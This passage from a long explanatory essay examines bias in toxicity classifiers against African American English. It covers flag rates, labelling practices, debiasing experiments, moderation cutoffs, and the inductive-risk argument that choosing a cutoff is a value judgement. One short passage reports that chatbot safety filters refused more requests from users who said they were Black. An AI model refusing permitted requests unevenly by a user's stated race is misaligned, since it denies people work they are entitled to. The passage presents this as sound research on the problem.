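Adding the two rates for each collection in the right-hand columns shows that the classifiers put over 99% of tweets containing the word into one of the two negative categories, whichever dialect they were in. The gap between the dialects narrows in those columns and in places reverses, but this is not evidence of less bias. The word occurs in 2.25% of the AAE tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones, so it can account for only about 2 of the nearly 14 points between the dialects' total flag rates in the 2017 rows (22.2% and 8.4%). Other words or features of AAE must account for most of the rest.

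Sap and colleagues also tested whether information about dialect or race changes how people label tweets. They asked online workers whether each of 1,351 tweets from the two collections could be offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweet, one also saw its likely dialect, and one was asked to consider the author's likely race. For AAE tweets, 42.5% of answers were "yes" in the tweet-only group, 33.1% in the dialect group and 30.1% in the race group.

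However, besides naming a dialect, the instructions told workers that certain words are harmless in AAE, which comes close to giving them the answer, and some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment is good evidence that labels depend on what raters know and are told, but it can't show which set of labels is right. The team also didn't train a classifier on the new labels.

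### One classifier across the range of cutoffs

The classifiers in the 2019 studies sorted each tweet into a category, so their error rates describe a single operating point. *How AI Fails*, by the independent researcher Subhojit Ghimire, covers the whole range of cutoffs for one model. Ghimire took 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 SAE tweets from the corpus that Blodgett and colleagues published, using only tweets whose dialect their model had assigned a probability above 80%. Ghimire then scored the tweets with toxic-bert, a free and widely used toxicity classifier.

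The mean toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for SAE. The mean "identity hate" score was 0.046 for AAE and 0.005 for SAE. The median toxicity score for AAE was only about 0.05, so the higher-scoring half of the AAE tweets must have averaged at least 0.5. The higher-scoring half of the SAE tweets can't have averaged more than 0.3. The difference is therefore large in the upper part of the scale, where operators place their cutoffs. In Ghimire's plot, the classifier flags a larger share of AAE tweets at every cutoff between the extremes.

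The shares in the plot are flag rates, though Ghimire calls them false positive rates. The two are the same only if all 20,000 tweets were harmless. Nobody had checked whether they were, and Ghimire acknowledges that some may have been toxic.

If toxic-bert gave harmless tweets the same average score in both dialects, and did the same for harmful tweets, the difference of 0.131 between the overall means would have to come from a higher share of harmful tweets in AAE. Because scores run from 0 to 1, that share would have to be at least 13 percentage points higher, which is hard to believe if abuse makes up 3% of tweets or less. The direction of the result therefore holds despite the missing labels, but the false positive rate at any given cutoff remains unknown.

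The dialect labels are a harder problem. One of the AAE samples printed in the paper is the single word "Smh" ("shaking my head"), which the dialect model scored as 90% AAE. Davidson and colleagues warn that the words a toxicity classifier penalises may also be words that the dialect model counts as signs of AAE. If so, selecting confident cases would produce an AAE sample with more swearing than AAE speakers typically use, and the gap would be partly an effect of the selection. The tweets were also not translations of one another, so comparing them can't separate dialect from subject matter or show, as the paper concludes, that toxic-bert penalises people for saying the same thing in a different dialect. Toxic-bert is also an old model, and its documentation recommends a successor that Ghimire did not test.

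### Language models as moderators

An operator can also moderate posts with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, by giving it a policy in plain words and asking whether a post breaks it. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four such models on HateCheck, a published set of short statements that its makers labelled hateful or not hateful. Many of the statements are templates with a blank for a group's name, so the same sentence exists for women, Black people, Muslims and four other groups.

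On the full set, the model GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false positives about Black people used reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group now use among themselves, and HateCheck includes such statements for only some groups. When Wang and Song compared only sentences that were identical except for the group's name, the model's false positive rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points above the average of the other six groups, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

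Much of the apparent bias therefore came from the mix of test sentences. But the experiment changes who a sentence is about and keeps the rest of the wording fixed, so it doesn't test the vocabulary and grammar that distinguish AAE from SAE. A small gap on otherwise identical sentences doesn't mean that AAE speakers are safe from false positives. False positives on reclaimed slurs, which the comparison leaves out, are closer to what those speakers encounter.

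In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, and labels from at least five members of the community concerned. They tested four general-purpose language models and four moderation models, with Perspective API as an older baseline. No system agreed reliably with the community's judgment, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities.

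When the annotators judged what kind of reclamation a post contained, they assumed that its author belonged to the group, which a platform often can't know. The comparison between systems also depends on cutoffs, because the researchers counted a post as derogatory at a score of 0.5 on Google's ShieldGemma and 0.7 on Perspective.

A few researchers have varied the dialect of the text being rated. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) asked three small language models to rate the toxicity of statements in 60 varieties of ten languages or language groups. Software or machine translation produced almost all of the dialect versions. On average, a model's accuracy in a dialect was within 4 percentage points of its accuracy in the standard variety, although for one model the difference was 14 points in Latvian. The models matched human ratings only about 49%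 of the time.

Similar accuracy does not guarantee similar false positive rates. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless statements, a model could flag 10% of the harmless ones and miss 30% of the harmful ones in the standard variety, but flag 30% and miss 10% in a dialect. It would be 80% accurate in both, and therefore perfectly consistent by the measure that Faisal and colleagues used.

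Chatbots' own safety filters can behave differently from moderation classifiers. Haq and Saldías (2026) found in *Dialect vs Demographics* that two open chatbot models refused fewer requests when the instruction was in AAE or Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English), and more when users said they were Black. They tried only one invented phrasing per dialect. Results for emotion detection are closer to those for toxicity. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that the best models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in text with many AAE features, and wrongly detected joy less often.

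False positive rates alone can mislead about which languages a classifier serves badly. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages on hateful statements without slurs and on harmless statements that resemble hate. The larger version of Qwen3Guard had its lowest false positive rate in Hindi written in Latin letters, at 19.9% compared with 26.2% in English. But it flagged little in Hindi because it recognised little. It missed 77.1% of the hateful statements in Hindi, compared with 8.6% in English, and its AUC for Hindi was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, a company that the paper says builds systems of this kind. The models were tested outside their intended task, so the rates are not estimates of everyday performance.

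Sabadin and colleagues also calculate how large a gap chance alone produces when a test covers many groups. With ten languages or dialects, 100 cases in each and a true error rate of 10% in every group, the highest and lowest measured error rates would differ by about 9 percentage points on average. A dialect can therefore rank last on a small test set by chance.

None of these experiments measures the false positive rate of a current language model on ordinary harmless posts in AAE and in SAE, the figure an operator would most want.

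### Where the higher scores come from

Part of the cause is how researchers find tweets to label. Abuse is rare, so they search for words that often accompany it. The search for the 2017 collection started from a public list of hate terms. Davidson and colleagues explain that AAE speakers used some of these terms more often than other people used the rest of the list, so the search returned too many AAE tweets. Workers then labelled most of those tweets offensive. A classifier trained on the collection therefore gets many examples of AAE, but hardly any from harmless tweets.

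General training text, by contrast, contains very little African American Language. Haq and Saldías cite an estimate that it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, partly because filters for quality and toxicity remove it before training. A language model trained on little ordinary AAE has few examples to offset the labelled abuse. More text may not be enough, however. Sabadin and colleagues point out that AAE is a variety of English, the language with the most data, and conclude that what a model learns from the labels matters as well as the amount of data.

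The people who label the tweets are another source of the disparity. Most of them saw each tweet without its author or the conversation around it, and some may have known little about AAE. According to Davidson and colleagues, 48% of the workers who labelled the 2018 collection lived in Venezuela, and the collection's creators did not examine whether this affected the results. Using expert labellers may not solve the problem, since a classifier trained on labels from feminist and anti-racist activists still classified AAE tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

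Harris and colleagues tested how swear words affect the scores of AAE tweets. They applied two classifiers, trained on the 2017 and 2018 collections, to 50,000 tweets that the dialect model rated at least 90% AAE. They then used software to replace the swear words in about 6,000 tweets with milder words of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass" and "man" for the n-word. The share that the first classifier labeled offensive fell from 96.2% to 64.1%, and the share that the second labeled abusive or hateful fell from 95.7% to 56.5%.

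Grammar made much less difference. The first classifier called 28.5% of all the tweets offensive, and 27.9% of those with features such as habitual "be". But every tweet in the sample was probably AAE, so the test compares AAE tweets with and without these features. It can't rule out that AAE grammar as a whole raises scores relative to SAE. Swear words don't fully explain the results either, since the reworded tweets were still more than twice as likely to be called offensive as the average tweet in the sample. Some of that difference comes from swear words that remained after rewording. In a hand check of 50 reworded tweets, 78% were free of swear words and kept their meaning.

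Sap and colleagues tested whether a single word explained the correlation between AAE and the workers' labels. When they removed every tweet containing the "-a" form of the n-word from the 2018 collection, the correlation between AAE and the label "hateful" fell from 0.14 to 0.05. The correlation with "abusive" did not fall and stayed above 0.35. Handling that word better might therefore remove much of the dialect disparity on a platform that looks only for hate speech, but it would not do so on one that also acts on rudeness.

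### When raters disagree about what is harmless

Whether a flag counts as a false positive depends on who decides what is harmless and what they are asked. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, workers given no information about dialect said that 42.5% of AAE tweets could offend somebody, but that only 26.9% offended them personally. A test based on the first question would label many more AAE tweets harmful than a test based on the second, so it would count fewer flags as false positives.

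Combining several raters' answers into one label also requires a cutoff. Suppose five people rate a post and each has a 30% chance of calling it offensive. The post will be labeled offensive 16% of the time if the label requires a majority, and 83% of the time if it requires only one rater.

Raters' beliefs also matter, though perhaps less than one might expect. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and 173 people to rate 571 posts, and measured the raters' politics and attitudes. Among the 641, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to find anti-Black posts racist (a correlation of −0.57) and slightly more likely to find AAE posts racist (0.09). These beliefs account for less than 1% of the variation in the ratings of AAE posts. Among the 173, conservative raters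 found AAE posts somewhat more offensive and more racist.

The researchers expected white raters to find AAE posts more offensive than Black raters did, but they found no significant difference. Hiring more Black raters, without other changes, might therefore do little to improve a company's labels for AAE. Raters who know the dialect well or have learned about it may be a better choice, and the researchers suggest both.

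Biased labels train a biased classifier, and if the same kind of rater labels the test set, the test labels can hide that bias from anyone who measures it. In an invented example, a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 SAE posts and 200 of 1,000 AAE posts, all of them harmless. Raters label the SAE posts correctly but wrongly mark 150 of the AAE posts as toxic, including 100 that the classifier flagged. The measured false positive rate for AAE is then 100 out of 850, or about 12%, instead of the true 20%, while the rate for SAE is still 10%.

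| | SAE | AAE, correct labels | AAE, biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts labelled harmless | 1,000 | 1,000 | 850 |
| Flagged posts among them | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Measured FPR | 10% | 20% | 11.8% |

The real gap in false positive rates is 10 percentage points, but the test shows 1.8 because it treats 100 harmless AAE posts as toxic. Both the raters and the classifier mislabeled those posts, so the test doesn't count them as false positives.

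The gap shrinks because the raters and the classifier mislabel the same posts. If the raters had mislabelled 150 posts at random, the classifier would have flagged about 30 of them, leaving 170 flags among the other 850 posts, and the measured rate would still be 20%. If the classifier had flagged all 150, the measured rate would be 5.9%, and it would seem to favour AAE. Shared mistakes are likely in practice, because a classifier learns from the labels of raters much like those who label its test set.

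In the 2019 results, the classifier that Sap and colleagues trained on the 2017 collection flagged 98.9% of the AAE tweets that workers had labeled offensive or hateful as one or the other. If some of those tweets were harmless, almost all of them would count as false positives once relabeled, and that correction alone would raise the false positive rate for AAE above the measured one.

### What debiasing has changed

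If biased data is the cause, engineers can try to stop the classifier from learning the bias, or they can repair the data. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared both approaches on the 2018 collection. One method trains a small model on the dialect estimates alone, then trains the main classifier alongside it to rely less on whatever dialect can predict. Another trains the classifier only on the third of the tweets that were hardest for an initial model to label correctly, on the theory that a classifier learns shortcuts from the easy ones.

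For the repair, the team used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If workers had labeled a tweet toxic but a classifier labeled the rewritten version harmless, the team changed the tweet's label to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets that had been labeled toxic. The team then measured false positive rates on AAE tweets, and flag rates on a separate set of 12,000 tweets by users who had stated their race.

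| Training | FPR on AAE | Flagged, Black authors | Flagged, white authors | Ratio of flag rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.74 |
| With the dialect-only model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 1.67 |
| Hardest third of tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.84 |
| Relabelled tweets | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |

Training on the hardest tweets lowered the false positive rate for AAE, but the classifier also flagged white authors less, and the ratio between the groups rose. An operator might have got much the same result by raising the cutoff. Relabelling, by contrast, reduced flags on Black authors by 16% and flags on white authors by only 4%, though the classifier still flagged Black authors about one and a half times as often as white authors.

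The paper doesn't give false positive rates for white-aligned tweets, so readers can't calculate how much the gap between the dialects narrowed. It also tests against the original workers' labels, which have the distortion described above. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and on average agreed with 84%. The researchers caution against using the method in real systems, because GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAE and can produce toxic text. They recommend getting better labels from people who speak AAE or know it well.

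Later attempts also had mixed results. Surana's reweighted model improved its summary metrics but flagged more harmless comments at a high cutoff, which shows that a repair can fail at the cutoff an operator uses. With language models, an operator can try to correct the policy by rewriting the prompt instead of retraining the model. Chance and Chang gave their systems explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. The definitions affected only the models that take their policy from the prompt, and changed those models' stated reasons more than their decisions.

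Wang and Song found a similar result for false negatives. One of their models, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical statements about other groups. When they added a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic, the gap was 6.7 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The definition does not mention immigrants, and with it the model missed more hate against them, and the gap for that group grew from 2.9 points to 6.7.

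## How a cutoff is chosen and why the choice is a value judgement

Debiasing has narrowed the gap between dialects in some experiments without closing it, and anyone who runs a toxicity classifier still has to choose a cutoff. Operators use several rules to choose one, all of which involve weighing the two kinds of error. Some rules require the operator to state how bad each kind is, while others leave the weighting implicit and so appear to need only data.

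### Rules in use

The easiest way to choose a cutoff is to accept the software's default. Scikit-learn, a popular free machine-learning library, predicts the target category whenever the estimated probability is above 0.5, according to its manual page *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*. The page calls such hard-coded rules "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". It distinguishes estimating a probability, such as the chance of rain, from deciding how to act on it, such as whether to take an umbrella.

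Operators who have labelled posts can try many cutoffs and keep the one that does best on some measure. Accuracy is one candidate. Another is F1, which combines precision and recall (the share of harmful posts that the system catches) in one number:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (flagged posts + harmful posts)

Some operators choose the cutoff that maximizes balanced accuracy, the default measure in scikit-learn's tuning tool, which averages the share of harmful posts caught and the share of harmless posts left alone. Others cap the false positive rate, cap the false negative rate, or flag only as many posts as their reviewers can read. An operator can also assign a weight to each kind of error and choose the cutoff with the lowest weighted total.

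The invented forum from the first section, with 500 harmful and 9,500 harmless posts a day and four possible cutoffs, shows how much these rules differ.

| Rule | What someone has to supply | Cutoff | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software default | nothing | 0.5 | 950 | 100 |
| Highest accuracy | nothing | 0.8 | 190 | 200 |
| Highest F1 | nothing | 0.8 | 190 | 200 |
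| Highest balanced accuracy | nothing | 0.5 | 950 | 100 |
| FPR of at most 1% | the cap | 0.95 | 19 | 375 |
| FNR of at most 10% | the target | 0.3 | 2,850 | 40 |
| At most 1,500 flags a day | reviewers' capacity | 0.5 | 950 | 100 |
| Lowest cost, if a false flag is four times as bad as a miss | the cost ratio | 0.95 | 19 | 375 |

With one model and one day's posts, an operator could defend any of the four cutoffs by citing a respectable rule.

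When reviewers' time is limited, the cutoff depends on traffic. If the number of posts doubles and the staff doesn't, the forum has to raise the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8, and some posts that moderators would have read on a quiet day stay up without review.

Filling the reviewers' time exactly may not be best either. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that 100 people might request. Each person has a 10% chance of asking for it unprompted and a 60% chance after an alert. With 40 places, the best policy is to alert the 60 people with the greatest need. If there are only 10 places and staff assign them at random among those who ask, the best policy is to alert the 30 people with the greatest need. About 25 people then request the 10 places, but most of them have a high need. A moderation queue that mixes automatic flags with users' own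 reports could behave similarly.

### The cost rule

Suppose a post has a probability p of being harmful. Write cFP for the cost of a false positive and cFN for the cost of a false negative, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the site flags the post, the expected cost is (1 − p)cFP. If the site leaves it alone, the expected cost is p × cFN. Flagging is at least as good when

(1 − p)cFP ≤ p × cFN

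which rearranges to

p ≥ cFP / (cFP + cFN)

Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) derives a slightly more general version, in which correct decisions can also have costs. If a false flag is four times as bad as a miss, the cutoff is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, so a post with a 75% chance of being harmful stays up. Elkan points out that it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true.

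The cutoff depends only on how bad a false flag is relative to a miss, so an operator doesn't have to put a dollar value on a wrongly hidden post. The cutoff is 0.9 if a false flag is nine times as bad as a miss, and 0.2 if a miss is four times as bad as a false flag.

The formula can also be used to work out the value judgement behind an existing cutoff. A cutoff of t on calibrated scores is the best choice only for someone who thinks a false flag is t/(1 − t) times as bad as a miss. At the default cutoff of 0.5, that ratio is 1, so hiding a harmless post is considered as bad as leaving up a harmful one. Maximising accuracy rests on the same judgement, since accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight.

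Maximizing F1 also sets how bad a false flag is relative to a miss, but this is harder to see. Flagging one more post adds 2p, on average, to the top of the F1 fraction and 1 to the bottom, so it raises F1 only if 2p is larger than the current F1. With calibrated scores, the best cutoff is therefore half of the highest F1 the model can reach. A weaker model gets a lower cutoff, which gives false flags less weight relative to misses. A model that can reach 0.8 gets a cutoff of 0.4, which treats a false flag as two thirds as bad as a miss. A model that can reach only 0.4 gets a cutoff of 0.2, which treats a false flag as one quarter as bad.

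Few people who choose F1 probably intend that. *How to select thresholds*, a customer guide from the moderation company Unitary, recommends F1 to anyone who isn't sure what to optimise, because it balances precision and recall. Balanced accuracy gives misses even more weight relative to false flags. It is highest when the site flags every post whose probability of harm is above the base rate. On the forum that means a cutoff of 5%, which treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false flag.

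Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines when applying the cost rule. A site might count a missed insult as a harm of 1 and a caught insult as a benefit of 1, but this counts the same insult twice. If a false flag is a harm of 4, the double counting lowers the cutoff from 0.8 to about 0.67. Costs can also vary from item to item, as Elkan notes of credit card fraud, where the loss depends on the size of the transaction. Using a single cutoff for death threats and insults ignores that missing a death threat is worse.

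The rule also works only if the scores are real probabilities. If a false flag is four times as bad as a miss, the formula gives 0.8, but the forum in the table above chooses 0.95 because its scores aren't calibrated. Given the forum's error counts, 0.8 does the least total harm of the four cutoffs only if a false flag is between about 0.13 and 1.02 times as bad as a miss. An operator who set 0.8 to protect harmless posts would in practice be treating a false flag as at most about as bad as a miss, and perhaps much less bad.

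### How defaults travel from vendor to site

Perspective API returned scores and left the cutoff to the websites that used it. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes this arrangement, drawing on interviews and published documents. A site could show the score to a moderator, warn the writer, or publish low-scoring comments without review. Jigsaw discouraged fully automatic removal because models always make some mistakes.

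Many sites used Perspective through third-party software that came with a default cutoff. One example is Coral, a commenting system that, according to Rieder and Skop, served nearly 50 news publishers in 12 countries, including the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*. According to Coral's *Toxic Comments*, its Perspective plugin had a default cutoff of 0.8. Commenters who scored above that got a warning and a chance to revise. If the revised comment still scored too high, Coral held it until a moderator reviewed it.

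The makers of Discourse, a forum program, suggest a cutoff of 0.9 for flagging a published post and 0.85 for warning a writer before posting. The cost rule supports the lower cutoff for warnings, because an unnecessary warning does less harm than an unnecessary flag. OpenDCAI's *PerspectiveFilter* (2025), a tool for cleaning collections of text, keeps only text that scores 0.5 or less. With these settings, a comment that scored 0.82 would trigger a warning on Coral but neither a warning nor a flag on Discourse, and *PerspectiveFilter* would remove it.

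People also borrow cutoffs from one model for use with another. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a user of a different toxicity model asked which cutoff to apply and mentioned the 0.7 that Perspective recommended to social scientists. The reply was that 0.7 sounded like a good starting point, but that the right value would depend on the use and on the tolerance for each kind of error.

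A cutoff copied from one setting to another can imply a different trade-off between errors. If a vendor calibrated its scores on a half-toxic test set, they are too high for the forum in the first section. A score of 0.8 there means only a 17% chance of harm, so a site that keeps the 0.8 default acts as though a false flag were about a fifth as bad as a miss. To treat a false flag as four times as bad as a miss, it would need a cutoff of about 0.987. Elkan gives the formula for this correction, but a site needs to know its own base rate to use it.

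Vendors' advice on choosing a cutoff varies widely. Unitary tells customers that the right cutoff depends on their data, policy and "risk appetite". For some categories it also offers two defaults, a low one for sending content to review and a high one for automatic decisions. For hate speech and hate symbols in video, these are 0.0033 and 0.4448. Unitary says its scores are uncalibrated, so these cutoffs can't be read as probabilities.

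Jigsaw will end its Perspective service after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and is offering no direct help with moving to another tool. It says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. In Discourse's support forum, replies to worried users recommend a language model instead.

### An audit of five commercial services

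In 2024, researchers in Germany sent about five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports both AUC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, and the error rates at the cutoff they used. Two of the test sets are especially relevant here. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written statements, and its hateful ones tend to avoid slurs. Civil Comments consists of longer, more explicit comments by people. Both of these sets were half hateful or toxic and half harmless.

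| Test set | Service | AUC | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | Perspective | 82.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| ToxiGen | Amazon | 79.2% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| ToxiGen | Google | 65.0% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Civil Comments | Perspective | 97.2% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Civil Comments | Amazon | 97.4% | 7.5% | 8.1% |

Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, even though it could often tell them from harmless ones. It scored a random hateful statement above a random harmless one 83% of the time, a higher rate than Amazon's service achieved. Many of the missed statements scored higher than most harmless ones but still fell below the cutoff.

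A lower cutoff would have caught more of the hateful statements but also flagged more harmless ones. If the scores followed normal curves with equal spread, catching half of the hateful statements would mean wrongly flagging about 9% of the harmless ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the site. On the forum, it would add about 740 false flags and about 127 correct ones a day, or nearly six false flags for each correct one. The higher cutoff, with its very low FPR, may suit a news site that is very reluctant to block its readers. Google's service has an AUC of 65%, so no cutoff gives good results, and the remedy is a better model.

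Hartmann and colleagues suggested that badly placed cutoffs might be part of the reason AUC tended to be higher than accuracy. That is plausible, but AUC is normally higher than even the best possible accuracy, so the gap between them overstates the effect of the cutoff. Perspective's accuracy on ToxiGen was 61.6%. Assuming the same normal curves, the best cutoff would have raised it to about 75%, so only part of the 21-point difference between AUC and accuracy comes from the cutoff.

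The audit also compared the advice that came with each service. Only Jigsaw gave real guidance on choosing a cutoff. In its documentation, OpenAI advised developers to choose carefully but didn't explain how, and Google left both the choice and the responsibility to its customers. Hartmann and colleagues want vendors to recommend cutoffs for particular uses. That would help small sites, but it would also give vendors' judgements more influence.

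### Cutoffs hidden in language models

Discourse's current set-up for toxicity detection uses a trigger word instead of an adjustable number. As *Setting up toxicity detection in your community* describes, an administrator connects a language model, gives it a prompt, and enters a word, such as "toxic", that triggers a flag when it appears in the model's answer.

A language model still computes something like a score. Before producing each word, it assigns a raw value to every candidate. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, convert the values for the two possible answers into a probability:

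P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)]

Here z_unsafe and z_safe are the raw values. A model that always gives the likelier answer is applying a cutoff of 0.5 to this probability. An operator can apply a different cutoff only with access to the raw values, not just the model's one-word answer.

Training partly determines how strict that hidden cutoff is. Developers show the model examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and a model trained on cautious labels answers "unsafe" more readily. The prompt also matters. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models either short descriptions of the forbidden categories or the same descriptions with detailed rules and exceptions. On 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky, of which people judged 27 unsafe, adding the rules and exceptions roughly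 halved the share that the models flagged.

The new wording has an effect similar to raising a cutoff, but it can change a model's criteria for harm as well as the confidence required to flag a post. The models' F1 scores also rose by up to 25%, but this doesn't establish that they got better at distinguishing harmful posts from harmless ones. When so few posts are harmful, flagging fewer posts can be enough to raise F1.

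Changing the model can move the hidden cutoff even if the policy text stays the same. With the full policy, GPT-5.6 had 31% precision and 58% recall on the random posts, while Gemini 3.5 had 55% and 67%. Those figures imply false positive rates of roughly 3.6% for GPT-5.6 and 1.5% for Gemini 3.5. A site that switched from Gemini to GPT without testing would more than double the share of harmless posts it flagged. Llama Guard, a model built for safety checks, hardly responded to the platform's policy. Its F1 was 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it came from, and adding the full policy did not close the gap.

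Ding and colleagues designed FlexGuard to let operators adjust the cutoff again. The language model returns a risk score from 0 to 100, and its designers suggest cutoffs of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose enforcement. They tested it on items that annotators had sorted into five levels of severity, from benign to extreme. The strict definition treats everything above benign as unsafe, while the loose one treats only the top two levels as unsafe.

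| F1 on users' prompts | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, with tuned cutoffs | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, with tuned cutoffs | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

The bottom row reflects the test set, where half the items are benign and the other four levels are equally common. Part of each model's decline therefore comes from unsafe items becoming rarer as the definition loosens. FlexGuard still has a clear lead under the loose definition. Qwen3Guard learned to separate safe items from unsafe ones, and moving its cutoff only partly sorts items by severity.

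The same experiment shows the weakness of the F1 rule. Ding and colleagues chose each older model's cutoffs to maximise F1 on a separate sample. Under the strict definition, this apparently produced a cutoff at which Llama Guard 3 flagged everything, since its F1 of 66.67 is exactly what a system would get by doing so.

FlexGuard's score estimates how severe an item is, so an operator can't put it into Elkan's formula. A score of 80 means a grave problem, not an 80% chance of one. The default cutoff of 40 matches a division in the training data, where Ding and colleagues placed items that earlier datasets called safe between 0 and 40 and items that those datasets called unsafe between 40 and 100. A site that keeps the default therefore roughly adopts the line that earlier labellers drew. Ding and colleagues describe definitions of harm and strictness as "inherently normative".

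### The argument from inductive risk

These examples support a short argument:

1. One model can run at many cutoffs, with different error rates at each.
2. Data alone does not pick one of them.
3. Picking one means weighing errors that fall on some people against errors that fall on others.
4. So whoever picks a cutoff makes a value judgement.

One model can clearly run at many cutoffs, unless its scores pile up at zero and one. Data can give the error counts at each cutoff, but an operator can't learn from those counts whether 760 fewer false flags are worth 100 more misses. Several of the rules above need only data as input because they already contain an implicit cost ratio, which is 1 for accuracy, 1/19 for balanced accuracy on the forum, and dependent on the model's quality for F1.

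Capping one error rate also requires a value judgement. An operator who insists on an FNR of at most 10% lowers the forum's cutoff from 0.5 to 0.3, which adds 1,900 false flags to catch 60 more harmful posts. That makes sense only if a miss is at least 32 times as bad as a false flag. Treating a limit as absolute, as some people do with rights, is also a moral position, and a fairly strong one. An operator who takes it might say that nobody should silence more than 1% of harmless writers, however much abuse gets through.

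When a site wrongly hides a post, its author loses a chance to speak, and when it misses an abusive post, the target and other readers are harmed. Most of the harm from either mistake falls on people other than the platform's managers.

The risk of being wrongly flagged can also differ by dialect. Suppose, under the invented score shift from the second section, that 90% of harmless posts are in SAE and 10% in AAE. A cutoff that keeps the overall FPR at 5% then gives an FPR of about 4.3% for SAE and 11.2% for AAE. The site meets its overall target, but harmless AAE posts are more than twice as likely to be flagged as harmless SAE posts.

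A value judgement here means a judgement about what matters and how much. It should still take account of evidence, such as how long wrongly hidden posts stay hidden or how many people leave a site after abuse. People can also make this judgement without realising it. A small publisher that installs Coral and never opens the settings page has probably not considered how bad it is to hide a harmless post compared with missing an abusive one, but the default cutoff still applies a particular weighting to its readers' posts. It seems fair to hold both the publisher and whoever set the default to 0.8 responsible for that weighting.

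The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that the evidence needed to accept a scientific hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. "This post is harmful" is also a hypothesis, and the cutoff sets how strong the evidence must be to accept it.

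Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Inductive risk, a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas showed that it arises well before the final conclusion. In research on whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which contained tumours. Classifying a borderline slide as a tumour risked needless regulation, while classifying it as tumour-free risked people's health. The workers who labelled AAE tweets for toxicity datasets also had to judge borderline cases, usually with less training.

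### Could the expert just report probabilities?

Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in 1956, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. A single hypothesis can bear on many decisions, and a mistake does more harm in some than in others, so no single standard for acceptance suits them all. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and that the people who face each decision should supply the values.

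Perspective came close to Jeffrey's ideal, because Jigsaw published a number and each site decided what to do with it. This is a good way to divide the work, since a children's forum and a political debate site have reasons to choose different cutoffs. But the site then makes the value judgement instead of the vendor. Jeffrey's objection shows that the engineer who builds the model need not pick the cutoff, but it doesn't refute the conclusion that whoever picks it makes a value judgement.

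Rudner had anticipated part of the objection. He argued that to report a probability of 0.8, a scientist must first accept the hypothesis that 0.8 is the right figure. A follower of Jeffrey can reply that having a degree of confidence isn't the same as accepting a hypothesis about it. That reply has some force for ideal reasoners, but it helps less with a toxicity score, because the people who produced the training data did have to accept or reject. Each rater chose a label, and somebody decided whether one "offensive" vote out of five was enough to count a post as toxic. The resulting score is the probability that those raters, under that rule, would call a post toxic.

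Jeffrey's division of labour also depends on vendors supplying calibrated scores and customers being able to use them. Unitary says its scores are uncalibrated, Perspective's scores did not correspond to any real base rate, and a language model that answers with one word gives no probability.

### Is a gap at every cutoff the model's fault?

Ghimire's plot for toxic-bert had AAE above SAE at every cutoff between the extremes. If the gap is there wherever an operator puts the cutoff, the cause must lie in the model and the data behind it, and it seems odd to blame the operator's choice.

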